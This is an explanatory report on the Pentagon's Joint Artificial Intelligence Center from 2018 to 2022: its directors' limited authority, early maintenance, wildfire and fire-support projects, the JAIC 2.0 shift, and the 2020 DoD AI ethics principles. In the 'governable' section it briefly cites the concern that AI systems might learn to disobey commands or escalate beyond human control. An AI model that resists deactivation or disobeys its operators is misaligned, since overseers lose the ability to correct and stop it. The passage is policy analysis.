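# Leadership of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), 2018–2022

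## What the JAIC was and what authority its director had

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC, pronounced "jake") was the central office for artificial intelligence in the US Department of Defense (DoD) from June 2018 to June 2022. Its task was to speed the use of AI across the armed forces and coordinate the AI projects that the military services and defense agencies were already running separately. Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan of the Air Force led it first, then Nand Mulchandani as acting director, then Lt. Gen. Michael Groen of the Marine Corps. In 2022 the department merged the center into the office of a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO).

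The military services have their own budgets and purchasing offices, and an office on the Secretary of Defense's staff cannot simply give them orders. The JAIC's director at first had very little authority over anyone outside the center. That authority later grew, but the director could never stop or redirect a service's project.

### Origins

The idea for the JAIC came from the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers from business, universities and nonprofits. According to GovAI's *JAIC*, the board called in October 2016 for "a centralized, focused, well-resourced organization" to advance applied research in AI and machine learning.

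DoD's first large step was Project Maven, a narrower effort set up in April 2017 under Jack Shanahan to analyse drone video with machine learning. Google held one of the contracts. Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* reported that it was worth only $9 million at the start, but that the company expected it to grow to $15 million and eventually $250 million. Google employees objected that the military could use the analysis to target lethal drone strikes, and the company decided to withdraw. Bob Work, the former deputy defense secretary who had founded the project, replied that the same analysis could save lives by stopping terrorist attacks or preventing strikes that would kill bystanders.

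Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan (no known relation to Jack Shanahan) established the JAIC by memo on 27 June 2018 and placed it under the department's chief information officer, Dana Deasy. He gave the center four tasks, according to the law-firm blog Inside Government Contracts. It was to launch large AI projects on urgent problems that several services shared; build a common stock of data, tools and expertise; work with industry and other partners; and help write standards for developing AI. The board had asked for a research center, but the JAIC was mainly an office for getting existing technology into use.

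He also wanted Project Maven to move to the JAIC, but the under secretary for intelligence was still in charge of it in January 2021. An official in that office described plans to transfer Maven's geospatial work to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and keep the rest for several more years. This account comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

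| Leader | In charge | Previous post |
|---|---|---|
| Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, Air Force | December 2018 or January 2019 to June 2020 | Director for defense intelligence (warfighter support) and head of Project Maven |
| Nand Mulchandani (acting) | June to October 2020 | The JAIC's chief technology officer |
| Lt. Gen. Michael Groen, Marine Corps | October 2020 to May 2022 | Deputy chief of computer network operations, National Security Agency |

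Jack Shanahan's starting date is slightly uncertain. His official biography, the U.S. Air Force's *Lieutenant General John N.T. "Jack" Shanahan*, gives December 2018, but on 12 March 2019 he told senators that he had been in the job "a little over two months", which suggests early January. The most likely explanation is that he started work a few weeks after the Senate confirmed him in December. Groen took over on 1 October 2020, according to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center's *Lieutenant General Michael S. Groen*. Like Shanahan, he came from intelligence. He had worked at the National Security Agency and, before that, had been the Joint Staff's intelligence director.

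### Coordinating and controlling

Patrick Shanahan's memo required the services and agencies to coordinate with the JAIC on each AI initiative costing more than $15 million a year. They had to consult the center, but the memo did not give it the power to pay for their projects, change their direction or stop them. For initiatives below that threshold, which DoD was to review every year, Shanahan "highly encouraged" them to collaborate with the center. The director was also to keep an account of AI initiatives across the department.

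In *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, his written testimony to a Senate armed services subcommittee, Shanahan (2019) confirmed the $15 million rule but said the JAIC would control neither the execution of the projects it covered nor the funding of the services' own initiatives. He expected the rule to get the services to use common tools, sound data practices and rigorous testing, and to share what they learned. Breaking Defense therefore overstated the JAIC's authority when it described the rule at the time as oversight of almost all AI work in the services and agencies.

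Suppose the Army plans to spend $20 million a year on software that predicts when its trucks will break down. The project is over the threshold, so the Army has to coordinate it with the JAIC, which it would not have to do for a $12 million project. The director records the project and can press the Army to use the center's shared tools and testing methods. The director can also offer staff time, cloud services or some money. If the Army still goes ahead with a closed system that no other service can use, the director cannot withhold the $20 million, because it is in the Army's budget, and has no power to stop the project. The director can only appeal upward, which in 2019 meant going to Deasy and then to the deputy secretary, who could direct the services.

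The center had more control over its own projects. It led what DoD called national mission initiatives, which addressed problems common to several services and drew their teams from across the department. The first ones included helicopter maintenance and disaster relief. A second category, component mission initiatives, belonged to a single service or agency. The JAIC could contribute funds, tools and advice to these projects, but the component ran them. Shanahan told the senators that the center would take on a greater role in such programs "over time, when properly resourced".

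Congress had meanwhile put the coordinating role into law. Section 238 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019, which President Trump signed in August 2018, gave the Secretary of Defense a year to name a senior official to coordinate the department's work on AI and machine learning, according to Inside Global Tech's *NDAA Renewal Addresses Uses and Implications of AI in National Security Context* (2018). That official became the JAIC's director. The duties included holding regular meetings of the officials concerned with AI across DoD. The section also called for a strategic plan, a departmental definition of AI and a study of where DoD stood. Section 238 let the director convene officials but gave the director no power to overrule a military service.

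The director also had no authority over research. Under the 2018 memo, the under secretary for research and engineering, then Mike Griffin, would keep promoting new AI technologies but had no specific role in the new center. One defense analyst told Breaking Defense that the relationship was still unclear. By March 2019, Jack Shanahan could describe a workable division of labor. Griffin's side, which included the research agency DARPA, would handle basic research and longer-term technology. The JAIC would put technology that was ready into use and send back data and users' comments. Neither office reported to the other, so the arrangement depended on goodwill.

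### RAND's 2019 review

In December 2018 the JAIC asked the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, to conduct an independent study along the lines Section 238 required. *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) drew on 68 interviews in DoD and other federal bodies, 34 interviews in industry and universities, and six historical case studies. A non-public annex reviews DoD's AI investments.

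Tarraf and colleagues found that DoD had given the JAIC a mandate to spread AI throughout the department without the visibility, authority or resource commitments to match, "making it exceedingly difficult for the JAIC to succeed". The center could not direct investments or halt programs that departed from DoD's strategy. It could catalogue AI projects, but they doubted that a catalogue would do much to spread AI. They were also unsure the catalogue would be sound, because it was unclear who decided what counted as an AI initiative. That ambiguity also weakened the $15 million rule, since a service that regarded its new radar software as radar rather than AI would have no reason to consult anyone. Many of the people Tarraf and colleagues interviewed in DoD and industry were unsure what the JAIC was for.

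The researchers offered two remedies:

- Give the JAIC budgetary and workforce authority over the military services. This would probably need help from Congress, and it ran against a reform of 2018 in which Congress had deliberately moved purchasing power back to the services.
- Leave authority where it was, but set up a council of the services' AI leaders under the JAIC's director, strengthen a central AI office in each service, and rely on the deputy secretary to settle disputes.

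The JAIC sponsored this study and stood to gain from it, which is a reason for some caution. Still, the central factual finding, that the director had no directive or budget authority, agrees with what Jack Shanahan had already told the Senate. The inference that DoD needed a strong center is more debatable. It relies heavily on the experience of private companies, and Tarraf and colleagues conceded that DoD resembles a conglomerate more than a single large company. They also allowed that a JAIC confined to standards and best practices might still make progress, only more slowly.

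### New powers in 2021

The center's budget grew from $89 million in fiscal 2019 to $242.5 million in 2020 and $278.2 million in 2021, but the JAIC had no acquisition authority, the legal power to award its own contracts. It usually bought through the General Services Administration or the Defense Innovation Unit, a DoD office that works with commercial technology firms. In May 2020, shortly before he retired, Jack Shanahan asked for acquisition authority and said that the lack of it was slowing the center down, according to C4ISRNET's *Congress wants to boost the prominence of Pentagon's AI center* (2020). Lindsey Sheppard of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the outlet that a technology office can have a good solution and then wait years for a contract to buy it.

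Congress responded in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021. Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* (2021) dates the act's final passage to 1 January 2021. Section 232 removed the chief information officer from the reporting chain and had the director report directly to the deputy secretary for two years. The act also gave the center a board of advisers. By then Groen was in charge and was shifting the JAIC from building its own AI products toward helping the rest of DoD adopt AI, a change he called JAIC 2.0.

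Section 808 gave the director the contracting powers of an agency head, according to the text agreed by House and Senate negotiators, which the contracting site Wifcon reproduces in *Acquisition Authority of the Director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center*. New contracts could not exceed $75 million in any fiscal year from 2021 to 2025. DoD had to send Congress a plan and then wait 30 days before the center could use the authority, and it had to demonstrate a working capability bought this way by 15 March 2022. The center would get at least ten full-time staff for the work, all from DoD's existing workforce. Its acquisition executive remained subordinate to the under secretary for acquisition on purchasing matters. The authority was to lapse on 1 October 2025.

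GAO described the $75 million limit as a total through fiscal 2025, but Inside Defense reported it as an annual limit. The annual reading is better because the agreed text sets the limit for "each of" the five fiscal years, which makes the total ceiling $375 million.

The purchasing authority covered only what the JAIC itself bought. On a service's program, the acquisition executive could only coordinate, by negotiating agreements and representing the center in working groups. In September 2021 the deputy secretary gave the director something closer to control, the authority to find, access, share and reuse data and AI models held anywhere in DoD. In the case of the Army's trucks, a director in late 2021 could have obtained the project's data, bought a different tool for other services to use, and taken a complaint directly to the deputy secretary, but the Army would still have decided what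 happened to its $20 million.

### What the director could see

To coordinate DoD's AI work, the JAIC's director needed to know what that work included. *Pentagon AI Efforts Disorganized* (Breaking Defense, December 2019) described AI spending as so diffuse that nobody was sure how much of it the new appropriations bill contained. A year later Congress, worried about poor coordination, ordered the director to produce an inventory of all DoD's AI activities. The first version arrived in April 2021, almost three years after Patrick Shanahan had told the director to keep an account of them.

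The inventory listed 685 projects and budget lines. Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022) attributes 215 of them to the Navy, 80 to the Air Force, 33 to the Marine Corps and about 125 to other defense organizations, which leaves roughly 230 for the Army. Only about 39 of the Navy's projects drew on procurement money, which buys finished equipment. The list omitted classified work and anything funded from operations and maintenance accounts, and the JAIC could not estimate how many activities were missing. It also could not give a total for AI spending, because AI had no budget line of its own.

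GAO examined that inventory and DoD's AI strategies and interviewed officials. It also surveyed 61 people in 39 organizations between June and October 2021, and 54 replied. Half the respondents used a definition of AI from a 2020 statute, and only 24 percent used the department's own. Respondents from 20 organizations thought unclear roles and responsibilities were hampering collaboration. Most collaboration ran through informal conversations, and one official complained of poor attendance by the services and agencies at the JAIC's subcommittees. GAO also found that DoD had never specified which organizations had to work with the JAIC. The survey was small and recorded perceptions, but the responses fit the founding memo, under which most collaboration was voluntary.

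GAO made seven recommendations, and DoD agreed with all of them. By GAO's count, DoD has since carried out six. The remaining recommendation is to issue guidance defining the roles and responsibilities of the services and other DoD organizations in AI work. As of August 2025, more than three years after the JAIC closed, DoD had not published the directive meant to contain that guidance.

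## How Shanahan, Mulchandani and Groen changed the center's work

The JAIC's leaders could use its money and staff to build AI products for military users, or to supply data, tools, contracts and advice so that others in DoD could build their own. In the case of the Army's truck software, the first approach would have the JAIC find a unit with a maintenance problem, hire a contractor, train a model on the unit's repair records and deliver the result. Under the second, the Army would do that work itself on a cloud platform run by the JAIC, perhaps through a contract the JAIC had negotiated.

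Building products takes engineers, data scientists and contracting staff for each one, so costs rise with every product. The center needs little authority to do this, because it can start with one willing unit. Enabling other offices costs less per project but requires a large early investment in a shared platform, and advisers who can work with offices across the department. It also depends more on authority, or at least goodwill, because a shared platform is of little use to a team that cannot get its data onto it.

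FedScoop's *‘JAIC 2.0’ moves away from building products* describes three phases: low-stakes products, then products for the battlefield, then "broad enablement". These correspond roughly to the tenures of Shanahan, Mulchandani and Groen. The order is right, but both changes began before the leader associated with them took over. Shanahan announced the turn to warfighting in 2019. JAIC's *Medical Artificial Intelligence*, a slide deck from May 2020, uses the name "JAIC 2.0" for a realignment that March, and Groen made the name public in November.

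### Shanahan's first projects

Shanahan started with about 30 people at the end of 2018, and the center had more than 200 by July 2020. Counts differ, probably because some include contractors. The slides show 26 government staff in December 2018 and 82 in February 2020, while *The Pentagon's AI Chief Prepares for Battle* (Groll, 2019) gives a total of 140 for December 2019.

In his Senate testimony, Shanahan described a project cycle with six stages. A team would identify a problem with the people who had it, build a prototype and integrate it with the systems they already used. It would then scale the product to more users and transition it to an organization that would run it. The last stage, sustainment, meant continuing to assess and improve the software. The teams Shanahan set up combined acquisition specialists, technical experts and people who knew the mission, and they worked alongside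 the units that would use the product.

Shanahan wanted the JAIC to give users a usable but incomplete product and improve it based on their comments, as Project Maven had done. Maven's initial software, fielded in December 2017, had delivered "50 to 60 percent" of the ultimate goal, he told Breaking Defense in 2019.

The cycle applied to both national mission initiatives and component mission initiatives, which were run by a single service or agency. The JAIC also used the national initiatives to build tools that later projects could share. Shanahan expected the number of component initiatives to grow in fiscal 2020 and was already discussing suicide prevention, talent management and base protection.

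Shanahan began with helicopters because the H-60 had enough data to train algorithms, the return on investment was easy to define, and the Secretary of Defense had told the services to get more of their aircraft ready to fly. Several services also fly versions of the H-60 (JAIC, *Mission Ready*, 2020), so a tool that worked for one might work for others.

Disaster relief let the center reuse Project Maven's video analysis on a mission that almost nobody would object to. In his testimony, Shanahan called the mission inspiring and life-saving. It was also practice for war, because tracking a wildfire means taking in live data from a fast-changing scene and coordinating several agencies. Shanahan told Roll Call that this had "applicability to what you encounter in combat" (*Pentagon using artificial intelligence to track wildfires, study chaos of combat*, 2020).

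### What the early products delivered

For the wildfire project, aircraft filmed a fire and a computer-vision model marked the burning areas in the video. Software then turned these into map positions and sent them to an app on firefighters' mobile devices. Before this, firefighters often received new maps only once or twice a day, and each could be eight or more hours old, according to JAIC (2019). Before field testing began, Greg Allen, the center's chief of strategy and communications, hoped to cut the interval to about an hour, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s AI Center is Developing Tech that Could Revolutionize Disaster Response* (2019). CrowdAI (2020), the contractor that built the model, listed the tool as in use in California, and the National Guard later took over its operation.

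The helicopter project had an unusually good partner in the Army's 160th Special Operations Aviation Regiment, which had run its own maintenance-data team since 2011. At the kickoff meeting, the regiment used live data to show that one engine type was the largest driver of cost, mission and maintenance problems in its MH-60M fleet. According to Slusser's *The Power of Data Analytics in Aviation Sustainment*, data scientists at Carnegie Mellon University then trained a model on the regiment's flight recordings and delivered it as a Python script. The regiment's developers packaged it to run on their network, and on a laptop for places with poor connections.

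The model estimates the probability of a "hot start", an early sign of failure in which an engine overheats as it starts up. The regiment used the estimates to schedule maintenance and to keep doubtful engines off critical or remote missions. Its mechanics already maintained the aircraft so carefully that the data contained few failures to learn from. The researchers addressed this partly by building the physics of the engine into the model, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Machine Learning Identifies Precursors of Engine Failure* (2021).

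A second tool corrected errors in repair records. Mechanics log each repair under a code for the component, and many of the codes were too general or wrong. The software reads the mechanic's written description and suggests the correct code. By December 2020 it had corrected more than 400,000 old entries, according to JAIC (2020). A maintenance official in Army special operations aviation said the partnership had produced these predictive tools three to five years sooner than his organization could have alone, but this is one user's estimate, published in the center's own press release. The regiment also spent its own money adapting the tool to two other helicopter types, which is better evidence of its value. It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to the JAIC, since Slusser attributes the tool to the regiment's data team.

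A JAIC project with Georgia Tech and the Air Force reconstructed corrupt sensor data covering 6,500 flight hours. Shanahan told Roll Call that a couple of data scientists had used AI to find offensive racial terms in Pentagon forms, which could save 10,000 labor hours a year compared with searching by hand.

Most of these figures count records corrected or data recovered, not how many more helicopters were ready to fly. In a request to industry quoted by iHLS, the center acknowledged that its maintenance work had trouble with the accuracy and completeness of old aircraft data, and with applying models trained on past records to live data.

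Few ideas got through the whole cycle. The health initiative started with 25 leads, and by May 2020 it had seven funded products, two of which were ready as prototypes. The slide deck with these figures has a blank where the number handed over to users should be. It also cites initial estimates of $7.5 billion in savings from faster disability decisions, a lot to expect from a program at that stage.

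### Mulchandani and the turn to warfighting

In 2019 Shanahan said the JAIC's biggest project for fiscal 2020 would be "AI for Maneuver and Fires", software to help commanders move forces and direct weapons. Inside Defense called it the center's first publicly acknowledged move into direct warfighting. Shanahan had lacked the money for it in fiscal 2019. By the time the work was under way, he was about to retire, and Mulchandani had to explain it to the public.

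Mulchandani was a plausible person to do that. He had spent 25 years in business and universities before joining the JAIC in 2019, whereas Shanahan's years in uniform and at Project Maven had caused some friction with technology companies. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI Gains ‘Overwhelming Support’ From Tech Firms* (2020) described Mulchandani as the better messenger for this reason. But DoD did not necessarily choose him for it. He was already the chief technology officer, and the May slides describe him as filling in until the Senate confirmed a three-star director.

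At his first press conference, on 8 July 2020, Mulchandani said the center had commercial contracts with all the major technology and AI companies, including Google. This showed that the Maven dispute had not cut the Pentagon off from Silicon Valley, but it was weaker evidence of whether those companies would work on weapons. In Nextgov's *JADC2 tops Pentagon’s artificial intelligence efforts* (2020), Mulchandani describes them as free to take on anything from cost-cutting to combat systems, so a company could accept cost-cutting projects and still refuse combat work.

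The center now had six mission initiatives, which MeriTalk lists as joint warfighting, warfighter health, business processes, threat reduction and protection, joint logistics (which had absorbed predictive maintenance) and joint information warfare. Mulchandani said joint warfighting was getting more money that fiscal year than the other five combined.

Much of the JAIC's warfighting work was to go through one contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton. In May 2020, with Shanahan still in charge, the General Services Administration (GSA) and the JAIC awarded the company a five-year task order worth up to $800 million. GSA (2020) lists the work as labeling and preparing data, developing AI products and moving them into existing military programs and systems. Booz Allen Hamilton (2020) described its role as "prime systems integrator", the company that coordinates the other suppliers and makes their parts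 work together.

Data labeling matters because a model learns to recognize a truck in a video from examples that people have marked as trucks. The Pentagon cannot send classified video to cheap labeling firms abroad, so Project Maven had needed contractors with security clearances to build a library of about 40 million labeled items. Shanahan told Roll Call that the services had abandoned promising AI projects because they could not label enough data.

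The $800 million was a ceiling. Spread evenly over five years, it would come to $160 million a year, about two-thirds of the JAIC's 2020 budget. About two weeks before the order was due to end in May 2025, the government had committed only about $443 million, according to the contract database HigherGov.

### The Fire Support Cognitive Assistant

Shortly before retiring, Shanahan had said that the military was about to field-test its first "lethal" AI. A reporter asked Mulchandani about this at the July press conference. Mulchandani gave few details about the product but did describe one warfighting project, the Fire Support Cognitive Assistant, which the JAIC was developing with an Army program office and the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory.

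Fire support is artillery or air power used to help troops on the ground. The people who coordinate it may have 10 to 15 chat windows open at once, with requests for fire mixed in with other messages. The assistant was meant to use natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with ordinary text, to summarize these messages and highlight the most urgent ones. A human operator would review the result and decide what to do. Mulchandani thought this was more practical than Maven's object recognition, which he considered unready for large-scale use. Online advertisers had already spent heavily on language processing.

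The software assistant would be lethal in the sense that it would help soldiers kill. If it worked, shells would land sooner, and it might influence which request an officer dealt with first. Breaking Defense noted that the Pentagon then used "lethal" loosely, for almost anything that made forces more effective in combat. The assistant would be more directly involved in killing than that usage suggests, but it would not choose a target or fire a weapon.

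Under Directive 3000.09, the DoD policy on autonomy in weapons, a weapon system counts as autonomous if it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from a person after someone has switched it on. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires senior review for many of them. VentureBeat quotes Mulchandani as saying that many JAIC products would go into weapons systems but that "none of them right now" would be autonomous weapons. By the directive's definition, he was right about the assistant, because a person still had to act on each request.

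The classification does not remove all of the danger. If the assistant leaves out a line saying that friendly troops have moved into the target area, the officer is still in control but approves the strike based on a faulty summary. How often this happens depends on how well the software performs and how much its users rely on it, which testing would have to establish. Shanahan argued that people already make such errors. He told reporters about an American aircraft that had hit a US Patriot missile battery in the 1991 Gulf War, and said he was convinced that AI would have prevented it. His claim cannot be checked, though software that compares several sources of data could plausibly catch some mistakes of this kind.

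Mulchandani's assurance also covered only the center's work at the time. Shanahan's 2019 plan for maneuver and fires had included "autonomous and swarming systems" as well as target development. Unlike a message sorter, a drone swarm could raise questions under the directive, depending on whether the drones carried weapons and who decided when to use them.

### Groen and JAIC 2.0

The case against building products one at a time rested largely on the JAIC's small size relative to the department. The May 2020 slides compared the JAIC's 150 people and $243 million with the department's 2.1 million people and $705 billion. At that scale, even a successful tool for one regiment made little difference. In April 2021 Groen said that the original business model had not been "transformational enough", according to Rev's *Pentagon Briefing Transcript on Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

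Groen's JAIC 2.0 shifted the emphasis to helping other offices adopt AI. The center would still make some products, but it would also write contracts for buying AI that other parts of DoD could use, and share what one office had learned with others that had similar problems. Groen described his staff as "archivists of best practice", who would ask one service how it was doing something and then tell the next. He did not want them to arrive as teachers. The center's new acquisition authority let it buy support services directly for the offices it helped.

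The main tool was the Joint Common Foundation, a cloud platform where a team could find data, write and test AI software, and share the results. Shanahan had described it in 2019. Edwards (2020) reported in *Lt. Gen. Michael Groen* that Groen expected it to begin offering services in 2021. According to MeriTalk, Groen told reporters that it was especially for users who lacked the infrastructure or technical expertise to do the work themselves. He later compared the planned library of trained algorithms to an app store.

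But the services already had their own development platforms, such as the Air Force's Platform One, and some had several. By April 2021 Groen was talking about "stitching" them together, according to FedScoop's *Six months into JAIC 2.0, DOD still needs to move faster*. Teams on different platforms would be able to share data and algorithms, and a security approval granted on one network would be accepted on another. This was a more realistic aim than moving everyone onto the JAIC's platform, since the director could not make the services give up theirs. In June 2021 Groen said that most AI running specific systems was "service-developed or service-led", as Defense Daily reported.

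Robert Work, by then vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, had once favored a much stricter approach modeled on the Navy's nuclear reactor program, in which a central office sets standards that nobody else can change. At the April briefing he said he had since adopted the commission's recommendations, including one to put an AI development team in every combatant command. These commands run US military operations in a region or a field such as cyber.

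Later in 2021 the deputy secretary launched an AI and data initiative that resembled this proposal. It sent experts to the combatant commands to find technical gaps and places where AI could help, according to FedScoop's *JAIC chief wants AI progress to be ‘slow and incremental’*. These teams suited the enabling model because they started from a command's own problems and because a solution for one command might work for the others.

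### Slow products and a slow department

Groen seemed to hold two views about the pace of change. At the April briefing, he said that he sometimes lay awake at night and concluded that DoD was not changing fast enough. Later that year, he told a cybersecurity conference that the JAIC was fielding AI through "slow, incremental progress".

In April Groen was talking about how quickly the whole department was connecting separate systems, making data visible and bringing in new technology, but at the conference he was talking about individual applications. He wanted to build a tool for one combatant command, earn its commanders' trust and then offer the tool to other commands, whose problems he thought were very similar. If he was right, working slowly and carefully on the first version would save time on later ones, but it would save little if the commands' data and procedures differed so much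 that each needed its own version.

Groen's approach contrasts more sharply with that of Shanahan, who wanted to field incomplete products quickly and fix them in use. Groen also had less choice about pace than his remarks suggest. According to ExecutiveGov's *JAIC’s Lt. Gen. Michael Groen*, he said that cost was "certainly a limiting factor" for the JAIC and that the center had trouble reaching everyone in the department who needed AI.

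Groen saw culture and process, rather than money or technology, as the biggest barriers to adopting AI in the Pentagon (Waterman, 2021, *JAIC Chief*). Shanahan had similarly warned the Senate in 2019 that more money and people would not by themselves change the institution. Groen's best example, in GovCIO's *How to Keep US Competitive in AI for National Security*, was an Air Force base that needs data from the Navy. Because of how DoD authorizes access to its networks, someone has to copy the data to a hard drive and fly it there. As director of the JAIC, Groen could point this out to both services and offer them a better system, but he could not order either of them to open its network.

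## The 2020 AI ethics principles and how the JAIC applied them

The Defense Innovation Board drafted the AI ethics principles, and Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted them on 21 February 2020. The JAIC promoted the principles and coordinated their application across DoD, but on ethics, too, it could only advise the military services.

Many accounts date the adoption to 24 February, the day DoD announced it in a press release, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*. The earlier date comes from a memo by Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks, issued the following year (Department of Defense, 2021).

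Congress had required the JAIC's director to help develop ethical policies for AI, and the Defense Innovation Board drafted its principles to support that work. The board spent about a year on the draft, according to its *AI Principles*. It held two public listening sessions, ran two exercises with DoD leaders and staff, and consulted lawyers, philosophers, computer scientists and human rights experts. It published the principles in October 2019.

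### The two versions

Both texts have the same five headings and cover combat and non-combat systems alike. The quotation marks below show the wording that changed.

| Principle | The board's draft | The text Esper adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | "Human beings" should use appropriate judgment and remain responsible for the development, deployment, use and "outcomes" of AI systems | "DoD personnel" will use appropriate judgment "and care" and remain responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI |
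| Equitable | DoD should take deliberate steps to "avoid" unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people | DoD will take deliberate steps to "minimize" unintended bias |
| Traceable | "Technical experts" should understand the technology, its development and its operation, with methods, data sources and documentation that others can audit | "Relevant personnel" will have this understanding, on the same basis |
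| Reliable | Each system should have a well-defined domain of use, and DoD should test its safety, security and "robustness" there throughout its life | Each system will have well-defined uses, and DoD will test its safety, security and "effectiveness" in them throughout its life |
| Governable | Systems should be able to detect and avoid unintended harm or disruption, and allow "human or automated" disengagement or deactivation if they show "escalatory" or other unintended behavior | Systems will be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, with "the ability to disengage or deactivate" any that show unintended behavior |

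Shanahan told reporters that lawyers had made most of the changes to adapt the language to the department. He said the final text kept "the spirit and intent" of the board's recommendations, according to Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence*. That is broadly fair, although some changes weakened the text and others strengthened it.

Removing "outcomes" matters most when people act carefully and the result is still bad. Suppose an officer uses the Fire Support Cognitive Assistant correctly, but its summary leaves out a warning about friendly troops, and some of them are killed. Someone would be responsible for those deaths under the board's draft, whereas under the adopted text the developers, the commander and the officer are responsible for how they built, fielded and used the software, and each may be able to show that they took care. The deletion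 releases nobody from legal liability, since the law of war and military justice apply either way, but it reduces what the principle adds to the law.

The switch from "human beings" to "DoD personnel" has a similar effect. Contractors build much of the department's AI, and their engineers are not DoD personnel. The board had raised the related worry that suppliers the government protects from lawsuits may take more risks in development.

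The change from "avoid" to "minimize" is easier to defend, because no developer could promise to avoid all unintended bias. The board itself thought that every AI system has some bias, since its designers have to choose data and measures of success. It also thought some bias was desirable, such as a targeting system's bias toward combatants and away from civilians. (It chose the word "equitable" over "fair" because DoD does not want its fights to be fair.) But "minimize" sets no threshold. One of the board's examples was software that recommends people for promotion after learning from biased past decisions. If developers cut the gap between two groups from ten percentage points to eight, they have reduced the bias, but the principle gives no way to tell whether they have done enough. However, the lawyers also removed the reference to harming people, so the adopted version covers more kinds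 of bias.

Shanahan cited the phrase "relevant personnel" as a change that went further than the board. He was right about this one, because under the draft, read literally, it would be enough for a laboratory engineer to understand the fire-support software, even if the officer relying on it did not.

The change from "robustness" to "effectiveness" drew less comment. Robustness is a system's ability to keep working when its inputs are unusual or an enemy is trying to fool it, and the board listed attempts to fool systems among its main concerns. A tester could include robustness under "effectiveness", but could also take the word to mean only performance in expected conditions.

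### Who can switch a system off

Air Force Times singled out the change to "governable" as potentially contentious. The board had debated whether to require a way for humans to deactivate a system, and had compromised on the phrase "human or automated." DoD then removed that phrase, but this did not eliminate a requirement for a human off switch, because the board's draft allowed deactivation to be automated instead.

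Agile Condor, a pod for the MQ-9 Reaper drone, is a good test of the principles. Army Col. Brad Boyd, the JAIC's director of joint warfighting, described it to reporters in September 2020. The pod would let the drone keep tracking its targets after losing contact with its ground station, according to Nextgov's *How the Pentagon's JAIC Says It's Prioritizing Ethics In Its AI-Driven Pursuits*. Nobody on the ground can tell the drone to stop while the link is down, so if it starts following the wrong vehicle, only an onboard program can detect the mistake and end the tracking.

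The drone satisfies the board's draft, because "human or automated" allows software alone to disengage or deactivate it. It also satisfies the adopted text, which requires an ability to disengage or deactivate the system but does not specify who or what must have it. Without the onboard program, the drone would fail both versions while the link was down. Neither version requires that a person always be able to intervene.

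The board explained in a footnote why it had stopped short of that rule. DoD already uses non-AI systems that nobody can turn off or recall after a certain point, and the board thought a higher standard for AI could constrain the department. It added that concerns about AI systems learning to disobey commands were "not unreasonable".

The revision dropped the word "escalatory", so the adopted text covers accidental escalation only as one kind of unintended behavior. The board had feared that AI systems on opposing sides might react to each other too quickly for officials to find a way out of a crisis. It had suggested safeguards like the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices reach a set limit.

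### From principle to requirement

A principle states an aim and leaves people to decide what it means in each case, while a binding requirement specifies who must do what, how others can check that they did it, and what happens if they didn't. For example, the principle that the Army's truck software should be "reliable" could become a contract clause under which the Army pays only if the software predicts at least 80 percent of breakdowns in trucks that were not in its training data.

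At the February 2020 announcement, officials said DoD would not field AI that did not meet the principles, but they admitted that they still had to define responsible AI, so there was not yet a test for whether a product complied. Shanahan proposed "non-obligatory language in contracts" asking companies how they planned to follow the principles. "I'm not suggesting enforcement at the beginning of it," he said, according to Nextgov's *DOD releases first AI ethics principles* (2020).

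The JAIC first attempted this in its request for proposals for warfighting AI, which led to the large Booz Allen Hamilton order of May 2020. Mulchandani, then still chief technology officer, said the center had tried putting its ethics policies into the request. He called this one of the first times DoD had done so and described a "huge internal debate" about how to apply the principles in code. MeriTalk reported his remarks but did not quote the ethics terms. Given what Shanahan had said three months earlier, the terms probably asked bidders to explain their approach, without setting a standard that a bid could fail.

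Meanwhile, the JAIC was training its own staff. Alka Patel, who joined the center in January 2020 according to ExecutiveGov, led its work on ethics policy and ran the Responsible AI Champions pilot that year. Fifteen people from the center's main functions spent nine weeks on case studies and discussions of how the principles applied to their own jobs, and were then supposed to teach their colleagues. The pilot set no requirements for any product. The JAIC reported "very positive feedback" from participants and called the pilot a success, but gave no measure of whether their work had changed.

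One of the participants was Jane Pinelis, the head of testing and evaluation. In August 2020 she said that ethical requirements are "very qualitative" and that her team had to turn them into something "very quantifiable for each product", according to Nextgov's *JAIC to expand ethics team* (2020). The center had bought test harnesses, which are programs that run a model on prepared data and report how well it did. A vendor could submit a model, get the results and try again. Later tests would check how the software worked with existing systems, with its human users and in realistic operations.

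This method suits some principles better than others. A tester can measure how often a model is wrong, compare its error rates for different groups, or time how long a shutdown takes. It is much harder to score whether an officer used "appropriate levels of judgment", because that depends on the situation and on what the officer knew. Pinelis also said that few JAIC programs were mature enough to go through every type of test, according to FedScoop's *How the DOD is developing its AI ethics guidance*.

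She told Nextgov that DoD would not move broadly beyond using AI for tedious processes until it knew how to test for the principles. Yet joint warfighting was already the JAIC's best-funded initiative. That is consistent with her statement if the warfighting products were still in development, as Agile Condor was, but the testing methods still had to catch up with them.

In February 2021 the JAIC sought agreements with companies that could test AI for any part of the federal government. The agreements had a ceiling of more than $249 million, according to Nextgov's *JAIC Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and 79 vendors eventually received one, according to JAIC. The solicitation listed in SAM Daily (2021) included the ethical principles as an appendix. This gave bidders the text, but an appendix binds a company only if the contract requires compliance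 with it. The law firm Perkins Coie reported that DoD had also included the principles in certain AI contract requirements.

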